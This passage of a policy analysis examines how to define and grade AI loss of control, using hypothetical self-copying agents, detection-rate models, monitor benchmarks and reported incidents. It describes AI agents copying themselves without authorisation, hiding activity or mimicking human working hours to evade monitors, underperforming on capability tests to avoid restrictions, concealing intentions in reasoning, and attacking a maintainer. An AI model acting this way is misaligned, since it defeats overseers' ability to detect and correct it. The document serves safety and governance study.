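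Gomez and colleagues classed only one incident under loss of control, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software project maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The incident produced only an alert. They don't explain this particular result, but under their rules any incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, so they can't have judged that a developer had lost control. The incident must have qualified for an alert either as a near miss that reveals a wider weakness or as an incident that matters across borders without being severe.

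The missing facts may explain why the trigger didn't apply. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it would have been difficult to say whose control had failed. The agent may also have been running exactly where its operator wanted it, in which case it behaved badly during a permitted run. Gaps in the definitions may also have contributed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, lists loss of control among the areas where these gaps are worst, because people understand the risk pathways less well.

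The exercise is therefore a nearly uninformative test of the trigger for unsanctioned operation. None of the ten incidents is a clear case of such operation, and the one that led to immediate escalation involved people directing an AI tool. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might make some of the judgment calls differently.

Their three conditions for acting before harm (split visibility, a narrow window, and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm) can still be applied to the hypothetical case. Day 1 meets the visibility condition. The window is also reasonably narrow, because by day 20 the copy rents outside computers and the developer can no longer stop it alone.

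The probability condition is the doubtful one. On the invented figures, an agent that runs without permission has a 20% chance of gaining resources and then a 5% chance of causing deaths, so the chance of deaths by that route is 1%. Gomez and colleagues don't say what counts as high, but few people would call 1% high. For a much more capable agent, the figure might be 30%, and the condition would plainly hold. Their trigger is therefore easiest to defend for strong models, although they wrote it to cover any loss of developer control.

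Their procedure also separates urgency from severity. The pre-harm trigger is the third criterion and the severity score belongs to the fifth, so an incident can be reported to other governments before anyone has rated its severity. Accepting the whole procedure does not yet give someone a reason to accept the fourth step of the argument.

### One case of smallpox

Gomez and colleagues modeled the trigger on the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *IHR Brief 2* names four diseases so dangerous that a country must report a single case immediately, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". Gomez and colleagues mention three of them (smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza), and the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications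 protocol* lists the fourth, polio.

For other diseases known to be able to spread internationally and do serious damage, officials must always assess an outbreak, but they notify WHO only if it meets set criteria. The regulations, as published by the Council of the European Union, give countries 24 hours from that assessment to report any event that "may constitute" an international emergency.

Those words matter for the AI argument because the rule justifies extreme urgency over a single smallpox case but still counts its severity as one sick person. A country that reports the case has not declared an emergency, and nobody records the deaths an epidemic would cause because of the report.

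Smallpox belongs on the list because doctors know from long experience what one case can lead to, and a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. Unsanctioned operation is a much looser category, ranging from a forgotten agent that runs through a weekend to a powerful model hidden on servers in several countries. Most cases resemble the diseases that officials assess before deciding whether to report them. A highly capable model that has copied its own weights to unknown computers is more like smallpox, and could reasonably be the first entry on a list of AI events that always require notification.

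### Expected deaths

The best case for the fourth step relies on expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. An event with a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths has 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected deaths are 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. Nobody has died in either case, but the first event is already very serious. The assessor can therefore enter expected harm under severity on day 1, when an ordinary reading of harm left nothing to enter.

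Now suppose the 10% belongs to a strong model that can break into hospital networks and plan for months, and the 0.01% to a weak model that usually loses track of its task within hours. Each starts an identical unauthorized copy of itself on day 1. Anyone who grades severity as "whatever it goes on to do" has to give the two events the same grade, because that phrase leaves out the difference between the models, even though the strong model's copy is a thousand times worse in expectation.

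*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars might affect the dangers of AI, considers the same two quantities. Its hypothesis is that such wars could change both the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if a powerful rogue AI is deployed. Adapted to this endpoint, the relation is:

expected harm = probability of unsanctioned operation × expected harm if it occurs

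An early endpoint gives an assessor a good way to measure the first factor, but the fourth step wrongly treats the second factor as a constant. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides loss-of-control risk into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. A hidden copy is some evidence of evasion and perhaps of motive, but it reveals little about whether the model can attack a network or help someone build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that severity also depends heavily on where and how people deploy a system, including its access to the internet, cloud computing and other tools.

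A defender of the fourth step could answer that the possible harm from the strongest models includes human extinction. A 0.01% chance of eight billion deaths is 800,000 expected deaths, so an assessor could justify the highest severity on day 1, almost regardless of which path the system would take.

It's a good answer for models of that kind only if the probability is roughly right. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected deaths fall to 0.8, and there is no record of past cases to help choose between that figure and 0.01%. The answer is also inconsistent with "whatever it goes on to do", because the 0.01% is an estimate of what the system would go on to do.

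A developer could make the estimate for each model instead of each incident. Before using a model, it would test the model's capabilities and decide how seriously to treat an unauthorized run. Any persistent run would count as catastrophic if the model was above some level of capability, and as a lesser incident otherwise. People would still argue about the level, but they would do so before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to explain one away.

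Recording expected harm can also lead to double counting, for example if an assessor records 100 expected deaths on day 1 and then adds the actual deaths on day 75. To avoid this, the assessor has to replace the estimate with the actual outcome or keep the two in separate columns.

A defender might argue that operation without permission is severe in itself, whatever its consequences, because people should decide what AI systems do. Singhal (2026) gives reasons to doubt this in *The Conscience Fallacy*. Singhal argues that a model is called rogue according to how far its behavior is from a line that people drew, so the same behavior can be rogue under one policy and permitted under another. Singhal also distinguishes security from safety. A system breaches security when it enters a state its owner's policy forbids, so unsanctioned operation is a breach by definition. Whether it is also unsafe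 depends on whether society tolerates the remaining risk.

If severity comes from the lack of permission alone, a developer can reduce its count of catastrophes just by permitting more. If the company in the hypothetical case had allowed its agents to start copies freely, the copy on day 1 would have been sanctioned but just as able to bring down the hospital's network. Singhal accepts that limits on a model's access can reduce real danger, and a developer presumably sets those limits where it expects trouble. Breaking a limit is therefore useful evidence of danger, but how useful depends on how well the developer chose the limit.

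### Reporting early and grading later

The nuclear industry rates the severity of failed safeguards even when no harm follows, but it rates them fairly low. The *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. It includes events that had no actual consequences but in which preventive measures did not work as intended. The version published by AERB, India's nuclear regulator, puts significant failures of safety provisions without actual consequences at level 2 and lists the 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden as an example. Level 7 is five levels higher, or roughly 100,000 times as severe.

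The IAEA also warns against using INES to trigger emergency action and says the scale is not a notification system for emergencies. It treats the speed of a response separately from the severity of an event, as does the procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed.

The same separation would work for unsanctioned AI operation. As soon as an engineer finds the copy, the company would report what ran, where, for how long and with what access. It would leave the grade until investigators knew more. Officials who took the label "catastrophe" literally might otherwise use the measures that Gruetzemacher reserves for the worst cases. Cutting a city's electricity would be excessive if one engineer could stop the program. Delaying the grade also avoids discouraging reports. Developers already have little incentive to report, and they will have less if every report is an admission of catastrophe.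 Civil aviation deals with a similar reluctance by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle.

If an event gets a low grade, managers may treat a lucky escape as a minor fault and spend accordingly. The remedy is to grade the event twice, once for the harm it did and once for the harm it could credibly have done. Gomez and colleagues did this with the exposed database in their test, scoring the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. The copy on day 1 would get the lowest score for actual harm whichever model was running. Its score for potential harm might be 2 for the weak model and 5 for the strong one, and a 5 would justify waking the chief executive.

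## Rival places to draw the line

Most published definitions of loss of control require more than an AI system operating without permission. Depending on the definition, the test may be how hard it is to regain control, how much damage the system does, or how many warning signs it shows. The choice of test determines whether the copy on day 1 counts as a loss of control.

Applying each definition to the same case makes them easier to compare. Suppose the hidden copy runs for ten days on ten of the company's chips before an engineer finds it and shuts it down within an hour. It works on a task that nobody set and harms nobody. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, it uses $7,200 of computing. The run meets the proposed endpoint because it is unsanctioned, autonomous, and persistent under any threshold of a few days.

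### How hard it is to regain control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios where at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible." The ten-day run does not meet the second condition, because one engineer ended it in an hour. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from present-day cases in which AI systems merely behave in ways nobody intended.

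Damage isn't part of their definition. If the copy had spread to computers with hundreds of different owners and only run a pointless calculation, it might have hurt nobody, but people might never have managed to remove every copy. That would be loss of control in their sense. Their line therefore falls later than day 1 but can still come before any harm.

The previous edition of their report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, pointed out that this left open whether to count cases where regaining control is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases but puts no figure on "extremely costly". Suppose the engineer knows that a copy is running somewhere in the datacenter but can't find it, and the company has to close the whole building for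 three days at $20 million a day. That $60 million loss might be extreme for the company but minor for a government.

### How much damage it does

Stix and colleagues did choose a figure. They reviewed 130 works on the dangers of AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 that described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They then compared the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The result was a scale with three degrees:

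- Deviation covers events that cause "some harm or inconvenience" but are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause "great damage or suffering" and are difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are "maximally severe and permanent", such as human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. It comes from a US government assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a different choice from the same document would have put the line much lower. (They say that none of their boundaries is meant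 to be exact.)

The ten-day run cost about 1/200,000 of the threshold. It is a Deviation at most, and perhaps not even that, unless the engineer's lost hour counts as an inconvenience. Stix and colleagues don't regard Deviation as loss of control. Their examples of Deviation include a coding agent that deleted a database despite instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. They worry that calling such failures loss of control would be "crying wolf" and might lead people to dismiss the threat as remote and speculative.

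That is a reasonable worry, and "loss of control" does seem the wrong name for an unwanted purchase. Their other argument is weaker. They infer that researchers reserve the term for larger events because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the threshold. But the least costly scenario came to about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so a line at $10 billion would have fitted the scenarios equally well. Their selection also favored scenarios whose outcomes could be priced, so it would probably have excluded one that ended when an AI began to run without permission.

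Their method also has no category for an event that is hard to stop but does little damage. Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, which gave each scenario equal scores on the two. The pointless calculation on hundreds of computers therefore fits neither category. It is too hard to contain to be a Deviation and does too little damage to be Bounded loss of control, unless the clean-up alone costs more than $1.4 billion.

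Apollo Research has since defined loss of control much more briefly, as a situation in which people "no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts" (*A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, 2026). This definition has no damage threshold, and the ten-day run arguably meets it until the engineer finds the copy.

### How many warning signs there are

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The ten-day run diverged from its authorized constraints, but the operator could still stop it, so it isn't loss of control by this definition either.

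They also propose a warning scale, adapted from the methods intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. It tracks seven behavioral indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, drift in a model's behavior, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

| Level | What observers have found |
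|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or indicators that are growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and/or autonomous operation that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
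| 5 | Failed control mechanisms and harm at scale, and/or successful pursuit of misaligned goals with effects that cascade through critical systems |

Level 4 is the first level to mention measurable harm, but it doesn't strictly require it. Because its definition uses "and/or", an AI system that runs outside its intended limits and undermines safety mechanisms could reach level 4 without hurting anyone.

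The ten-day run looks like level 2 because it was an isolated incident in real use. But the copy took computing power it had no right to, and if it also deceived its operators, an assessor could find two indicators in one system and choose level 3. Level 4 seems too high because an engineer reversed the situation. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still do that in theory.

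In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology later considered several incidents in which AI agents had acted on real systems without authorization, and rated them level 2. It identified three indicators in one of the incidents, which would have been enough for level 4 on some readings of the criteria. The Institute seems to have given more weight to how isolated the incidents were.

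The scale is awkward for grading a single event because the level depends partly on what has happened elsewhere. The same ten-day event might be level 2 if no other company had seen anything similar, and level 3 if four others had. That is sensible for a government judging how worried to be in general, but less useful for a company deciding how to record what its own agent did.

### Control of what, and by whom

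Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that writers on loss of control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. On their view, control has levels and always belongs to someone in particular. If the company's goal was to monitor every copy of its model, it failed for ten days and so lost control at that level. It kept control of its wider business, and the hospital lost no control.

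| Test | Result for the ten-day run | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned, autonomous and persistent operation | Meets the endpoint | The developer hadn't authorized it |
| Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Not loss of control | One engineer could stop it |
| Deviation, Bounded or Strict loss of control | Deviation at most | It cost far less than $1.4 billion |
| The operator can't prevent, constrain or revert outcomes | Not loss of control | The engineer shut it down |
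| Warning levels 0 to 5 | Probably level 2 | It was an isolated incident in real use |
| Ability to set and achieve goals | Loss of control at a low level | The company failed to monitor every copy |

The results differ partly because the tests need different information. With complete logs, an assessor on day 5 could establish that the copy was running without permission. To apply Bengio and colleagues' definition that day, the assessor would have to judge how hard the copy would be to stop. To apply the degrees that Stix and colleagues propose, the assessor would have to judge how much damage it would do. The proposed endpoint is easier to apply because it leaves out both questions, which are the hardest to answer but also the ones most people care about.

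### What the endpoint misses

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without running outside its authorization. Shlegeris gives examples in the Redwood Research post. A model that many people use as a companion could slowly manipulate public opinion. A model that writes intelligence analyses could introduce carefully chosen errors that lead the CIA to recommend a foolish war. Another might sabotage safety research, so that its developer believes a dangerous model is safe. People may check some of the answers in each case and still miss the bias, because no single answer looks wrong enough to reveal it.

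Apollo Research's threat map includes a related danger inside AI companies: a misaligned system that helps develop new AI could pass its misalignment on to its successors. The AI company has authorized the research and will probably authorize the successors too, so an assessor who counts only unsanctioned operation might record nothing even after every model in the company shared the flaw.

The warning scale does better here in principle, because it counts deception and scheming wherever the model is running. But it only works if someone notices them, and Shlegeris's examples are dangerous because nobody does. The definitions based on damage or on the difficulty of regaining control would eventually apply, but perhaps after the foolish war had started.

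A developer can also authorize the operation that does the harm. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other, which they class as Bounded loss of control because in most cases people could eventually contain the consequences. If the developer had approved the military's use of the system, and the system ran only where and when it was supposed to, the bombing would not meet the proposed endpoint. The AI need not be misaligned, since Stix and colleagues expect that ordinary malfunctions could also cause disasters.

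The hardest omission to fix is the gradual loss of oversight. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control, in which people's control weakens because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions. They cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results don't show that society is losing control, but they do show how a person can remain formally in charge of an AI system while becoming less able to overrule it.

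Most of the rival definitions also miss this. Bengio and colleagues discuss over-reliance in a separate section and leave it out of their account of loss of control. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. Tkeshelashvili, in the Institute's interview, says the greatest danger is a loss of control so slow that people recognize it too late to do anything about it. Yet the seven indicators describe the behavior of AI systems, and a hospital whose staff stop checking an honest, authorized system might show none of them. Chin and colleagues' definition covers this case best. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, even with systems far below superintelligence.

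Defenders of the endpoint can answer that it was meant to cover only one kind of danger, so it isn't faulty for missing others. This is fair as long as nobody concludes from a year without unsanctioned operation that the AI was safe that year.

### What it includes by mistake

An endpoint can also catch too much. Suppose a large company's automated checks find 1,000 persistent unauthorized runs in a year, of which 998 are forgotten jobs and two are hidden copies. If an engineer spends an hour on each, the reviews take about half of one person's working year, which is worthwhile to find the two copies. If the company instead halts all its AI work for a day after each finding, nearly three findings a day would keep that work stopped for most of the year. The harm from false alarms therefore depends mostly on how the company responds to them.

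Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. They also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to identify when people lost control. Both points are reasons to record small events, even if nobody calls them loss of control.

Raising the minimum duration that "persistent" implies is one way to reduce false alarms. But a minimum measured in days would still include a forgotten program that produces the same sales report every night for three months, and it would exclude the brief run on a few chips that worries Shlegeris.

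A minimum level of capability would better separate the sales report from the hidden copy, and it fits the argument that severity should reflect expected harm. But the minimum is hard to set and measure. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require, and at what level. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. If low scores exempted a model from the rules on unauthorized runs, models that hide their abilities would escape scrutiny.

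A minimum based on access looks more practical. Because so little is settled about capabilities, Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on conditions outside the model: where people use it, which resources it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. They propose this as a way to prevent loss of control, but it would also work as a filter. An unauthorized run would count only if it could reach something like the internet, a payment account or the model's own weights. The run that produces the nightly sales report, which can write only to a single folder, would not count. An investigator can usually check access from the company's records. But a capable agent may have gained access that the records don't show, so the filter should also include any run that tried to gain more access.

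Assessors could also use several endpoints side by side. Shlegeris's two-part safety case similarly treats direct catastrophe and rogue deployment as separate things to rule out. Unsanctioned operation could prompt an internal investigation, while a case in which regaining control would be extremely costly could involve emergency planners. Losses above $1.4 billion would concern a national government whatever the cause. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, supports this kind of division. It warns that people who confuse the degrees of loss of control may overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

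With several endpoints, a developer can also describe the same year in different ways. A company with ten unsanctioned runs and no Bounded loss of control could truthfully announce that it had not lost control of its AI that year. To prevent this, developers would have to choose their endpoints in advance and publish the results for all of them.

Even a full set of endpoints would miss what happened to the clinicians, because their skills faded without any event an investigator could date. To catch this, a hospital would need a regular measurement, such as having its clinicians read some scans each year with the AI switched off.

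## Whether undetected cases are worse than detected ones

Suppose the company's agent starts two identical copies of itself on day 1. An engineer finds one on day 10 and shuts it down, and nobody ever finds the other. Both ran without authorization long enough to reach the proposed endpoint, so an assessor who considers only that endpoint would count two equal harms. Most people would rightly worry much more about the copy that is still running, but that doesn't mean the company deserves a better grade for the copy it found.

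### Five ways a case can turn out

An assessor needs to distinguish at least five states, not just "detected" and "undetected", because people can find an agent and be unable to stop it, or find its traces long after it has stopped.

| State | Example | Does it reach the endpoint? | Can an incident register include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the attempt | An access control blocks the copy before it runs | No | Yes, as an attempt |
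| Detected and stopped | An engineer shuts the copy down on day 10 | Yes, if it was persistent | Yes |
| Detected but not stoppable | The engineer finds it after it has spread to computers the company can't reach | Yes | Yes |
| Found only later | An audit finds records of a copy that ran last spring | Yes, if it was persistent | Only after the audit |
| Never found | The copy runs and nobody learns of it | Yes, if it was persistent | No |

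An assessor making a forecast can grade all five. Before the year begins, the assessor might assign a 6% chance to a copy that somebody finds and stops and a 1% chance to one that nobody ever finds, and estimate the expected harm of each. A register, however, lists only events that somebody has noticed, so it always contains zero never-found cases, whether the company checks every night or never checks.

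A developer can estimate how many cases it is missing. It could start 20 harmless copies of an agent without telling its monitoring team and see how many the team finds. If the team finds 12, its detection rate is 60%. Six real cases in the register would then suggest about ten in total, four of them undetected. This works only if the real cases are as easy to find as the planted ones, and an agent that tries to hide is probably harder to find.

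### What detection is worth

A simple model shows how much the chance of damage can depend on detection. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. While an unsanctioned copy runs, damage arrives at an average rate of λ per day and detection at an average rate of μ per day. If detection comes first, people contain the copy with probability c, and if they fail, damage follows. The chance that damage comes first is λ/(λ+μ), and the chance that detection comes first is μ/(λ+μ), so:

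chance of damage = λ/(λ+μ) + (1 − c)μ/(λ+μ)

Suppose c is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, which means that a copy nobody finds takes 100 days on average to do damage.

| Detection rate μ | Average wait for detection | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per day | 2 days | 12% |
| 0.02 per day | 50 days | 40% |
| 0 | Nobody ever finds it | 100% |

With a two-day wait for detection, only about 2 of the 12 percentage points come from damage that occurs before anyone notices. The other 10 come from failed containment and would remain even if detection were instant. With a 50-day wait, damage before detection accounts for 33 of the 40 points, so faster monitoring would help a great deal.

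The copy is equally dangerous in all three rows, but a forecast should still rate it as worse when nobody is likely to find it, because nobody will interrupt it.

Finding a copy also has benefits that the model leaves out. Engineers can learn how it started, close that route and search for other copies that used it. They may also learn what other copies might do, since all of them have the same weights.

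The response to a detected agent sometimes extends well beyond that agent. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the case as one of OpenAI models inside another company's infrastructure, and notes that Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defenses to find the agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened security and extended monitoring.

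Detection was not the only reason for this, because OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. But a company can't respond to an incident that nobody has found. If it finds one and tells nobody, other developers learn nothing from it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for employees who want to disclose a problem.

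### What constant rates leave out

The 100% in the last row of the table is partly an artifact of assuming a constant damage rate and no end date. Under those assumptions, every undetected copy eventually does damage, even a forgotten program that in reality would have kept producing the same sales report. At the same rate, an undetected copy has only a 26% chance of doing damage in the first 30 days. A more realistic model would also let some copies stop by themselves.

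Constant rates can make slow detection look better than it is. An agent that has had two months to acquire money and computers is harder to contain than one that started yesterday. Suppose the chance of containment starts at 90% and shrinks by about 5% a day, so that it halves every two weeks. If the shrinking rate is δ, the chance of damage becomes:

chance of damage = 1 − cμ/(λ+μ+δ)

With δ at 0.05, the chance of damage rises from 12% to 20% when detection takes two days on average, and from 40% to 78% when it takes 50 days. Most of the benefit of detection then depends on detecting cases early.

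The damage rate may also change over time. An agent that needs six weeks of preparation is unlikely to do anything harmful in the first week, whereas a constant rate would imply some expected damage by then. A monitor that takes two days on average to detect such an agent would almost certainly find it before it was ready, but one that takes 50 days on average would miss it for the whole six weeks about 43% of the time.

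An average detection rate can also obscure cases that are never detected. Suppose a company detects half of all copies at a rate of 0.5 per day and can never detect the other half. The average rate is 0.25, which gives a 13% chance of damage in the original formula. The correct figure is 56%, the average of 12% for the detectable copies and 100% for the rest. A developer that reports only its average speed of detection could make its monitoring look excellent while missing half the cases, and the problem is worse if it misses the most capable agents.

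Finally, the model treats damage as a single event of fixed size. It counts a copy that deletes a file the same as one that brings down a hospital, so the percentages can't be used to grade severity without an estimate of the harm's size.

### The same failure either way

One argument against grading detected operation as less severe is that the controls failed whether or not anyone later detected the copy. The company meant to stop its agents from starting unauthorized copies, and it failed twice on day 1. If the grade is supposed to measure prevention, both copies should get the same grade.

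The discovery may also have been luck. For example, the engineer might have been investigating an unusually large electricity bill. If the company's real detection rate is 0.02 per day, it has only about a 6% chance of finding a copy within three days. If it happens to find one on day 3, that copy may do no harm, but the next one still has a 40% chance of doing damage. Grading the company on the lucky result would make it look safer than it is.

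Not all early discoveries are lucky, though. If a company checks every running program each night and finds the copy the next morning, it deserves some credit. To tell luck from good monitoring, an investigator can ask how the engineer found the copy and whether the same method would usually find another. Tests with planted copies might help answer the second question, as might past incidents if there have been enough.

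A lower grade for detected cases would also give companies a reason to define detection loosely. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests when monitors notice that a coding agent has gone rogue, meaning it has departed from its authorized task in a way that causes or risks harm. Its dataset contains 9,429 records of agents at work, based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and marks the step at which each rogue agent first departed from its task.

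One monitor searched for 847 fixed patterns and flagged 86% of the rogue runs. But the alert came at the departure or within the next three steps in only 23% of the runs it flagged, or about 20% of all rogue runs. Random timing would have done about as well. More than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Monitors that judged the meaning of an agent's actions were about four times better on timing, but no method combined prompt alerts with high coverage and few false alarms.

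AI models generated these records, which average about 13 steps and are tidier than real logs, so the exact figures may not apply to an agent that runs for weeks. The gap between 86% and 20% is still a good reason not to treat an alert as proof of detection. A company could install a monitor that flags nearly everything, ignore most of its alerts, and later claim to have detected whatever went wrong. Time to detection should be measured up to the point when someone able to act understands there is a problem.

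The failure to prevent the run therefore needs its own grade, alongside those for actual and potential harm, and this grade is the same for both copies. Containment can lower the grade for potential harm, but an alert alone shouldn't.

### Does a lower grade reward looking?

Suppose two companies each have ten unsanctioned runs in a year. The careful company finds eight of its runs while they are happening, and the careless one finds two. An outside auditor later finds half of what each company missed. The table compares four ways of scoring them, where a higher score is worse.

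| Scoring rule | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for each run the company finds | 40 | 10 |
| 1 point for each run the company finds | 8 | 2 |
| The same, plus 5 for each run the auditor finds | 13 | 22 |
| 1 point for each run the company finds, plus 5 for every other run, using an accurate estimate | 18 | 42 |

Under the first rule, the careful company scores four times worse than the careless one because it searched for unsanctioned runs. Reducing the score for each detected run from 5 points to 1 lowers the careful company's total but still leaves it four times worse. The order reverses only when missed runs also add points, either because an auditor finds them or because a forecast includes them. A lower score for detected runs therefore rewards searching only if someone outside the company is also checking for missed ones.

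Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company that saves this money and finds nothing has no cases on its register, so treating detected cases slightly more leniently is unlikely to persuade it to monitor.

The discount can also encourage complacency by making prevention seem less important. In the model, a company with 40 unsanctioned runs a year and an average wait of two days should expect nearly five of them to end in damage. A company with four runs and an average wait of 50 days should expect fewer than two. The second company is safer despite its slower monitor because its agents seldom start such runs. Any scheme that gives credit for detection should therefore publish the number of runs and the number of blocked attempts beside the grades.

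### Hiding, or merely unwatched

Two copies can go unnoticed for ten weeks for very different reasons. One disguises its activity as approved work, while the other doesn't try to hide but uses computers that nobody monitors. Both have the same time to detection, and the register might describe both as "undetected for ten weeks".

OpenAI has described a gap of the second kind. Before August 2026, its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and the training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. An agent in an uncovered run would not have needed to hide. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.)

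Broader monitoring is a good remedy when nobody is watching an agent, but an agent that is hiding may adapt to it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, reports interviews with three experts about possible signs of a rogue AI. One sign was activity that continues day and night, unlike a human hacker's. All three experts doubted that this sign was reliable, and one expected a rogue AI to imitate human working hours by pausing overnight. Three interviews can't establish what a real system would do, but a monitor that depends on a single sign like this could fail.

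A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has a similar weakness. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motivations. OpenAI's system examines whatever reasoning is available, along with the agent's actions and the model's internal activity. OpenAI knew about this weakness and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

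If an agent hides, its case should get a higher grade for potential harm. Hiding suggests that the agent can recognize oversight and work around it. It also gives the company less reason to trust its other clean records, since other copies of the model may be hiding too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly place strategic concealment at level 4 of their warning scale. An agent that went undetected because no one was watching doesn't provide this evidence about the model, although it may reveal a serious failure by the developer and could still do just as much damage.

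Investigators won't always be able to tell whether an agent hid its activity or the activity simply went unnoticed. A missing log may mean that an agent deleted it, that an employee did, or that nobody recorded the activity. The investigator should look for positive evidence of concealment, such as altered records or behavior that changed when monitoring began. Without that evidence, the register should give the reason as unknown, because assuming an innocent explanation would be convenient for the developer, and assuming concealment would treat every gap in the logs as evidence of a scheming AI.

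Response targets can also obscure how long activity goes undetected. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is fast, but the time is counted only from when the system flags the activity. If an agent hides for three weeks before that, the company can meet both targets and still take three weeks to detect it.

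### Outside the developer's computers

A 90% chance of containment is plausible for an internal case, because the developer can turn off its own computers. For an external case, the chance is probably much lower. If that chance, c, is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of damage is 80% with an average wait of 50 days before detection and 71% with a wait of two days. The faster monitor lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, compared with 28 in the internal case.

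Removing every copy gets harder as the number of copies grows. If responders have an independent 90% chance of removing each copy, their chance of removing all of them is about 59% with five copies and about 12% with 20. They also have to know how many copies there are.

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one datacenter, and cover cases that a developer can easily stop without outside help. Class 1 measures shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, or disrupt networks. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one datacenter is unlikely to be in only two or three.

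An internal copy usually needs only a Class 0 response. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can rule out a real problem is a good example, since a mistaken pause slightly delays the company's research and has little effect on anyone else. Class 1 measures affect other people far more, and they work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would require extremely confident verification before anyone used them. Officials may not get that confidence quickly, so an external agent can gain time even after somebody has found it.

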